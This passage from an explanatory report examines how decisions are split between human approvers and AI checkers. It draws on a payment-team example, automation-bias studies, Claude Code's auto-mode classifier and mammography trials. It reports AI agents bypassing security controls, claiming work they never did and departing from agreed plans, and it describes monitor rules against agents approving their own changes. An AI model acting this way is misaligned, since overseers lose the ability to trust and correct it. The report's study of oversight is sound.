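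The same idea applies when a manager is too busy to review every payment above the threshold. If 60 payments a day exceed €750 and the manager can read only 20 properly, the cost of a review becomes the saving lost by not reviewing the next-best payment, instead of €15. If that saving is €40, the threshold rises to €2,000.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trained a system to follow a reviewer's changing reliability. With accuracy curves from three real image annotators, it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that assumed constant reliability. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning how reliability usually changes over a session. Feedback on recent answers mattered more when the reviewer departed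 from that pattern.

The system gets that feedback only on cases it sends to the person. If it has stopped sending cases to a tired manager, it can't detect that the manager has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending some anyway. They also want people to be able to override the system, because it takes over more cases when it rates a person as unreliable, and that rating may be wrong.

A routing system thus has some authority, even if it never approves a payment. *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) gives routing to a separate "manager" agent. In a simulated grid world, the manager learns to choose which team member acts next, using only the results. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unclear accountability among the risks when a model and a person share a decision.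 In the payment team, someone would have to answer for the routing as well as for the approvals.

### Automate, delegate or assist?

Most of the work above used simulated reviewers. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested routing with members of the public, who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against known answers.

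In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw this probability for every statement. When it was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, which is better than chance. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI. The researchers concluded that the AI should decide the cases where it is confident and people should decide the rest. They then tested this division and several alternatives on new participants.

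| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Person decides, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| Person decides, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, person the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, person the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

AI assistance helped when people had to decide every case. Once the AI took the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the others made no measurable difference. If the same held for a payment team, the manager could judge the referred payments without seeing the AI's estimates and lose almost nothing. This would also keep the manager's errors less correlated with the AI's.

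GPT-4o is now an old model. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues combined the first-stage results with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, to predict how the best arrangement would change. The share of statements sent to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every case and could see Sol's estimate, the result would be 83.0%, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone.

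Averaged over the cases referred to people, the gain is about 5 points with GPT-4o and 3 with Sol. If a review costs €15, the average referred case would need about €300 at stake to justify a person's time with GPT-4o, and about €520 with the newer model, Sol.

Even the 0.4 points may be too high. The prediction assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever AI produced it, but statements that are still hard for a much better model may well be hard for people too. The answer key was also imperfect, and of 20 apparent errors by Sol that the researchers checked, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. On the other hand, the participants were amateurs checking encyclopedia facts. A manager who can phone the supplier can get information that no model can look up, and could help far more on payments where that information matters.

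### Why the less accurate member might decide

The manager's error rate, treated as fixed so far, may depend on who has the authority to decide. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can give a decision to a person or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants. The person can learn more about what the options are worth, but only by making an effort, and has less reason to make it if the AI will decide anyway.

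A simplified version with invented figures shows how this can favour the person. Suppose the manager investigates 70% of unusual payments when the manager makes the decision, and 20% when the AI decides and the manager only passes on the findings.

| | Right decisions with the facts | Right decisions without them | Share investigated | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager has authority | 95% | 75% | 70% | 89.0% |
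| AI has authority | 98% | 85% | 20% | 87.6% |

The AI decides better than the manager with or without the facts, but the company still gets more decisions right by leaving authority with the manager, because the facts are then found more often. This holds as long as a manager without authority would investigate fewer than about 31% of the payments. A large enough improvement in the AI would also reverse the result. If the AI were right 90% of the time without the facts, giving it authority would make 91.6% of decisions right.

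Athey and colleagues find that an organisation that wants a person's effort is more likely to give that person authority, and may also invest less in making the AI reliable or adopt a biased one. This is because the person gains little by investigating if a very reliable AI is available as a fallback, and has more reason to investigate if the AI favours choices they dislike, to find out whether those choices are justified. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), in an article about the model, compares the danger of reduced effort to people falling asleep at the wheel.

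The argument depends on three conditions. The organisation can't simply order the effort or pay for it directly. The person must care how the decision turns out, because otherwise authority is no reward. And the effort must uncover something the AI doesn't already know. A manager who only cares about clearing the queue by five o'clock doesn't meet the second condition, so having the last word won't motivate that manager to make the effort.

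In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, showing people the AI's estimate reduced three measures of effort by about a tenth, with little effect on the quality of their own information. They cite an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%. Neither figure measures what happens when a person loses the decision altogether, and the example above assumes a much steeper fall. Before a company keeps a worse decision-maker to preserve effort, it should probably measure that effort, for instance by counting how often the manager opens the documents.

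### What happens when they disagree

If both the manager and the AI judge a payment, the company needs a rule for disagreements. Under *human override*, the manager's verdict stands. Under an *AI veto*, a payment needs the manager's approval, but the AI can still block it. The company can also refer disagreements to a third party, such as the second person in the tie-break described earlier. Or it can give the two *asymmetric rights*: the AI may approve a payment by itself, but only a person may refuse one.

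Under blind review, a manager who can override the AI is deciding alone, and the AI's work is wasted. Override can help only if the manager sees the AI's verdict and changes the decision for good reasons. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's estimate and made the final decision did better than people who didn't see it, but slightly worse than the AI alone. The case for override therefore rests mostly on the other reasons given earlier for keeping people involved, such as the law. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override them.

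An AI veto is equivalent to series approval. A false alarm could leave a supplier unpaid indefinitely, so there needs to be a way to resolve the veto. One solution is to turn it into a referral to a third person after a day. The team must then decide whether the payment waits or goes out if that person doesn't answer.

The asymmetric rule is parallel approval, since a payment stops only if the AI and a person both reject it. This suits decisions where a wrongful refusal does the most harm. With supplier payments, a wrongful approval usually does more harm, so the company would do better with a rule that lets the AI refuse a payment but allows only a person to approve one.

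### Denials of care in US health insurance

American health insurers work under asymmetric rules. When a doctor requests a treatment, the insurer may check whether it is medically necessary before agreeing to pay. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, forbids an insurer's software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity and reserves those decisions for licensed clinicians. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making an adverse determination, even in part. Arizona's law, effective July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the public Medicare programme, also require a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

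These rules restrict refusals and leave insurers largely free to automate approvals. Under a December 2025 executive order, the Justice Department is to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal those laws, which remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. The federal government uses the same division in WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in six states in January 2026. Contractors use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, and a licensed clinician must make any denial.

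The asymmetry directs human attention to denials, where a mistake harms the patient and may be impossible to undo. A wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. But insurers also pay for the review, and have little reason to make it thorough. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months using a system that flagged them in bulk, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Arizona directly addresses this kind of nominal review by requiring doctors to review each case individually and use independent judgment, though a regulator would need records of what the doctor looked at to enforce this.

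### The collision over Überlingen

Any of these rules is better than leaving the last word undefined. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later the jet's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb, while the cargo plane's TCAS issued one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

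TCAS would have kept the planes apart if both crews had followed it. The controller was handling two workstations alone. He did not know which manoeuvres TCAS had instructed, because its instructions did not appear on his screen, and he repeated his own. German investigators later found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. In the Russian crew's manual, the controller's instructions were the most important safeguard and TCAS was an additional aid, while other guidance prohibited manoeuvring against TCAS, so each crew could cite a rule it had followed.

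In a payment team, for example, the AI could tell a clerk to hold a payment while the manager emails the clerk to release it, with neither message mentioning the other. The clerk has ten minutes before the bank's cut-off and no written rule about whose instruction to follow.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, afterwards made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, and must report that they are doing so. Once an aircraft leaves its assigned path to obey TCAS, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it clear of other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

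## How well people check what an AI proposes

The worked examples so far have assumed that the manager's error rate is known. In the approval experiments described below, the share of bad proposals that people caught ranged from about one in seven to three in five. Where a manager falls in that range depends a good deal on how the company sets up the approval.

### What an approver has to do

To stop a bad payment, the manager has to notice that it deserves attention, understand what it would do, judge whether it is sound, and be free to refuse it.

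People who watch for a rare signal are more likely to miss it as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). A good AI checker therefore makes the task harder for the person who checks after it. In the earlier example of series approval, the AI passes on 8,920 payments a year, of which only 10 are bad. A manager who reads about 35 a day would see a bad one roughly every five weeks. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system is generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

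How well a reviewer understands a proposal depends on what the request shows. A manager who sees an amount, a supplier's name and a green tick can't tell that someone changed the bank details last week. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate 23 kinds of failure, such as bypassing a security control or reporting work that the agent never did. Participants tended to expect the kinds they rated as more severe to be harder to notice. Showing the reviewer the agent's full log is of limited help, because the log lists events in order and the reviewer still has to work out which ones matter.

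Even a reviewer with all the information can misjudge it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote small programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal, and the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers succeeded 57% of the time and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an approver apparently needs to know the work itself and can't rely on knowing the tool.

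Finally, refusing has drawbacks for the person who refuses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person who approves an agent's actions is usually also waiting for the results. One developer told Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". The payment manager may also face an impatient supplier or, as in the earlier example, have to justify refusals but not approvals.

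### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to use an automated system's output as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Mosier and colleagues, covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the manager accepts a fraudulent payment that the AI cleared. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when the manager rejects a good payment because of a false alarm.

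Researchers first described the bias in aviation, but some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Wrong suggestions were far more common in this experiment than bad payments are in the worked example.

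Training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. After adjustment, this group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than those of the group with error-free recommendations. The gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice.

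Believing that a judgement came from an AI can also change how people check it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave more than 1,300 teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which they attributed either to a person or to an AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark when they believed an AI had given it.

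### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of an approval gate. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and it can ask its user's permission before each action. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an AI checker would review these actions by default on several subscription plans, and it published the experiment to support the change.

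Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

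The testers refused 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The AI checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the AI checker had let through.

Based on these counts, if every command had needed acceptance from both a person and the AI, as in series approval, the team would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the AI alone. This assumes that people would behave the same way with an AI also checking. People caught 15% of the commands that the AI blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands the AI missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

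Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the AI's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, though fatigue and habit are the more obvious explanations.

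The testers had little reason to care about the result, because the code was not theirs and a wrong click could not delete their files or lose them a customer. A manager about to release €48,000 would probably look harder, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of that manager's detection rate. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a fraudulent invoice usually looks ordinary.

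Anthropic was also assessing its own product, at a time when it wanted users to accept fewer interruptions. Its account of the experiment does not include how many safe commands the people or the AI refused, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100% on the reported measure. Still, people would have had to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the AI, and higher stakes alone may not improve their checking that much.

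### What an approval rate can show

According to the same report, Claude Code's users in ordinary use refused 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. If one payment in a hundred is bad, a manager who judges every payment correctly accepts 99% of them, and a manager who never looks accepts 100%. The manager in the earlier examples, who accepts a fifth of the bad payments and rejects a tenth of the good ones, accepts 89% overall and would look like the most careful of the three. To detect carelessness, a company needs to know whether people approved the bad requests, which the experiment with the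 swapped command measured.

People may also sensibly give some requests more attention than others. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could evidently give more than one answer). But 77% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone who skims harmless requests and reads dangerous ones carefully could approve nearly everything and still be a good checker. These answers are self-reported, though, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against software that treats repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

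The higher refusal rate for plans suggests asking for approval at a point where the reviewer can see the purpose of the work and easily change it. A plan comes before most of the work, so refusing it wastes little, and approving one plan can replace dozens of separate approvals. The payment manager could approve Monday's payment run as a whole, with its total, new suppliers and any changed bank details listed at the top. The evidence for this is indirect. Users may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% refusal rate doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. Nobody tested that by planting a dangerous plan among the ordinary ones.

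Approving the plan also fails as a check if the agent then does something else. Of the 6,623 accounts of agent failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from Reddit, 11.5% described an agent departing from an agreed or expected course. Software would have to compare each payment with the approved run and hold any that differ. The company could keep a separate approval for steps it cannot undo. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

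### Does human review add accuracy?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

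Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.23). The result depended heavily on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

In one experiment with three tasks, an AI judging whether hotel reviews were fake was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, a human approver helps least with work that the AI already does better, which is where a company most wants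 a check.

The experiments cover only the tasks researchers chose, and their results vary widely. Comparing a combination with the better of the person and the AI is also a strict test, since a company often doesn't know beforehand whether its manager or its AI is the better judge. Even so, newer and largely separate evidence shows a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the case for routing in the previous section. The human checks on the agents' work were small, and the studies differ in other ways, so this is only tentative evidence that dividing the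 task improves results.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments on simulated welfare decisions, with 5,798 people, in which human approval did not reliably correct an algorithm's errors and could add to them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

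Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, reports a study in which doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. When ChatGPT gave the second opinion instead, the results were worse than ChatGPT's diagnoses alone. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because they picked out what was relevant in additional information. A payment manager might do the same by phoning the supplier.

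### Remedies for routine approval

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks people to approve 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that asks them to approve five, because reviewers tire. Too many requests also lead people to turn off the approval step. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

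However, people don't necessarily check requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. One group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, an AI allowed eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

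| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| AI screens, user decides the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Most people in the third group chose "ask" for most kinds of action, then approved 67% of the unrequested ones. The group that had to review every action approved 40%. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the third group, so the groups may have differed from the start. Some of the "errors" are also debatable, since a user might be glad of a $12 insurance policy. A session with 18 requests is also too short to show the decline that Anthropic saw after 50. The experiment doesn't refute the case for fewer gates on a long working day, but a company that removes gates should measure whether people check the remaining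 requests any better.

A company can test how well a manager checks payments by planting false ones in the queue, provided that the system cancels any the manager misses. Planting two a week would give about 100 tests in a year. If the manager caught 80, the true detection rate would probably lie between 72% and 88%, which is far more informative than an approval rate. The tests cover only the kinds of fraud that someone thought to plant.

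It is less clear whether planted errors also keep people alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a failure that the software had pointed out, but in 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that the extra alertness after a failure fades quickly. Success on hidden defects did rise from 28% to 51% after participants saw the results of their first round, although practice could explain part of the increase.

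**Required reasons.** There is little evidence on whether requiring people to give reasons makes them check more carefully. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI's help, found that how intensively people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. This supports making people verify, but a manager who has to fill in a box for reasons may just enter the same sentence 35 times a day. It seems more promising to ask a question that the manager can answer only by opening the documents, such as when the supplier's bank details last changed. The manager should have to answer it when accepting a proposal as well as when refusing one.

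A similar remedy, which has been tested better, points the reviewer to suspicious cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians reviewed ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three different models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Because the signal also relies on AI judgment, it would help least when all the models miss the same error.

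**Protected time.** Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks when they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect, so the figures don't prove that participants who missed it would have found it with five more minutes. But the successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. For the payment team, this could mean short review sessions away from the month-end rush and a limit on payments per session. The company would have to let payments wait once the manager reaches the limit, because otherwise the manager would just rush the last few reviews.

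### What review is for besides catching errors

A company may have reasons to keep human approval even if it doesn't improve accuracy, such as the legal requirements and public trust mentioned earlier. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. In those cases, the relevant comparison is between people with AI and people without it, and on average the AI helps. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks whether the public's trust is warranted, given how often people fail to recognise wrong outputs.

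Review can also preserve skill. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice people get for when they must take over. A manager who still works through some payments from scratch will be better prepared to take over when the AI fails.

The experiments above score people against a right answer, so they mostly leave out judgments in which the manager changes what the company intends to do rather than correcting an AI error. For example, the manager might refuse a payment that matches every document because the company is in dispute with the supplier, or pay a small firm early because that firm is short of cash. These are real uses of decision authority, but the manager still has to read the payment to make them.

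## How well an AI agent checks, and how people respond to it

A company that doubts that its manager checks payments carefully may let an AI agent approve some of them by itself. The agent will also miss some bad payments, and the clerk and the manager may work differently once it is in place. Claude Code's AI checker, which blocked far more dangerous commands than people did in the experiment described above, is a useful example because Anthropic publishes the checker's rules in detail.

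### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In *auto mode*, a second AI model called the classifier reviews the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's documentation gives the order of the steps:

1. The software applies any rules that the user or the company has written. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or send it to a person.
2. If no rule settles the matter, an action that only reads information or edits files in the project's own folder goes ahead without review, with a few exceptions such as protected files.
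3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, which approves or blocks it.
4. After a block, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule that applied, and can look for another way to do the task.

A payment agent built like this could read invoices and draft entries freely but would need a verdict before sending anything to the bank.

By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking the user, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Auto mode sets aside these very broad rules, because otherwise most commands would never reach the classifier.

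By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing live systems and destroying files that existed before the session. Several of its rules separate proposing an action from approving it. The agent may not approve its own code changes, merge a change that no person has approved, or start another agent that runs without approval or isolation. A payment agent would need a similar rule against approving its own drafts or raising its own spending limit.

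A user can lift many of these blocks with a message in the conversation, but it has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and it normally covers only one action. The classifier is never allowed to approve a "hard deny", such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own hard denies.

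Some actions always go to a person, including any that the user's rules reserve for one. Auto mode also pauses if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The software then asks the user about the action, and auto mode resumes once the user approves one. Users can't change these thresholds. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. If a payment agent blocked three invoices in a row from one supplier, the manager should look into it, because the agent might have found a fraud or might not know that the supplier had changed its name.

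If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. The software also denies an action when the classifier fails to return a verdict. Denying by default is safer for payments, though a supplier might wait all weekend to be paid.

### What the audit of real sessions can show

The experiment with paid testers used planted commands, but Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Severity ran from 0, for a reversible change on the user's own machine, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7.

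At severity level 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic did not assign the modes at random, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from auto mode to checking each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and auto mode looks safer than it is. Careful users may also prefer manual approval, which would make auto mode look less safe than it is.

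The share of flagged sessions that contain serious harm can also differ between modes when harm is equally common in both. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 6 of which contained serious harm, and the safety system flagged all 6. If it flagged 95 manual sessions in total and 250 in auto mode, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions. These totals are invented, but Anthropic's percentages alone can't rule out something similar.

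The grading model may also miss some of the same harm that the classifier missed. A better test would randomly assign sessions to the two modes and have people grade a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not. The audit does show that serious harm nobody had requested got through in both modes.

### AI as a second reader of mammograms

Breast screening offers much stronger evidence. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and women with a suspicious result return for further tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* ranks AI-assisted breast screening among the best-supported uses of AI in diagnosis because researchers have tested it in a randomised trial.

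That trial, MASAI, assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to either standard double reading or screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. The AI's score therefore determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but the radiologists decided whom to recall.

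*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, which was almost the same size. The AI group had 772 false alarms, only seven more than the other group. Some of the additional cancers were at an early stage and might never have caused harm, but most were invasive.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The trial was designed to test whether AI would raise the rate by more than 20%, and it showed that AI did not. The 12% difference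 between the groups could easily be due to chance, though AusDoc reported in its headline that AI cuts interval cancers by that much.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader entirely with an AI system made by Google, which MASAI did not do. They tested this on past mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London centres. A pair of human readers settled any disagreement between the first reader and the AI, an arrangement close to the hybrid confirmation tree described earlier. At one centre, a pair also reviewed cases that the first reader and the AI had agreed to recall.

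| | MASAI: with AI v. two readers | Warren and colleagues: with AI v. two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 v. 5.0 | 7.8 v. 7.6 |
| Women without cancer recalled | 1.5% v. 1.5% | 3.2% v. 3.5% |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 v. 1.76 per 1,000 women | 12 v. 8 of 136 caught at screening |
| Readings by people | 44% fewer | 46% fewer |
| Final decision | Radiologists | The first reader and the AI if they agreed, otherwise a pair of readers |

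In London, the number of cases that needed a pair of readers rose by 53%. If such a case takes five times as long as a single reading, the total saving in reading time falls to about 40%. The increase depended on the existing rule, and was 142% at the centre that had used pairs only for disagreements and 22% at the one that already sent every recall to a pair. A payment team that replaces one of its checkers with an AI should therefore weigh the time spent resolving disagreements against the time saved on checks.

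The pairs corrected most of the false alarms, but they also overruled the AI in 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The AI or the first reader had flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, and the pairs recalled only 12 of them. Some of the overruling was understandable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cases where experts had recorded the tumour's position. In another 24, it had marked only the right place. A better explanation of the AI's alarm might have persuaded the readers to recall some of these women. Similarly, a payment agent might be wrongly overruled less often if it named the altered bank details instead of just reporting "suspicious".

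The German study PRAIM tried a different order, in which radiologists recorded a verdict before seeing the AI's, as in the compromise between blind and exposed review suggested earlier. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the screening of 461,818 women by 119 radiologists. When a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the AI strongly disagreed, the software showed an alert prompting the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They kept the final decision on recalls.

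PRAIM was not randomised either, and its results show how much that can matter. Some radiologists used the AI software to read mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. Before adjustment, the AI group had more recalls than the comparison group, at 44.5 per 1,000 women compared with 38.4. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists involved and the AI's tags, the AI group had slightly fewer recalls, at 37.4 compared with 38.3, and more cancers detected, at 6.7 per 1,000 compared with 5.7. Anthropic's audit reports no adjustment of this kind.

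These results only partly apply to payments. Screening programmes eventually learn about most of the cancers they missed, while a company may never discover a padded invoice. An AI's error rate can also change at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's system at 12 NHS sites, where live images differed enough from past ones that the cut-off for raising an alarm needed adjusting.

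### Missing context and unwritten aims

An AI checker can base its decisions only on the information it receives. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages, most of the agent's actions and the project's written instructions. In its standard form, it does not receive file contents or command results, which keeps outside text from influencing its decisions but also leaves out facts that might matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intention is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the user's systems, and that it may block harmless actions.

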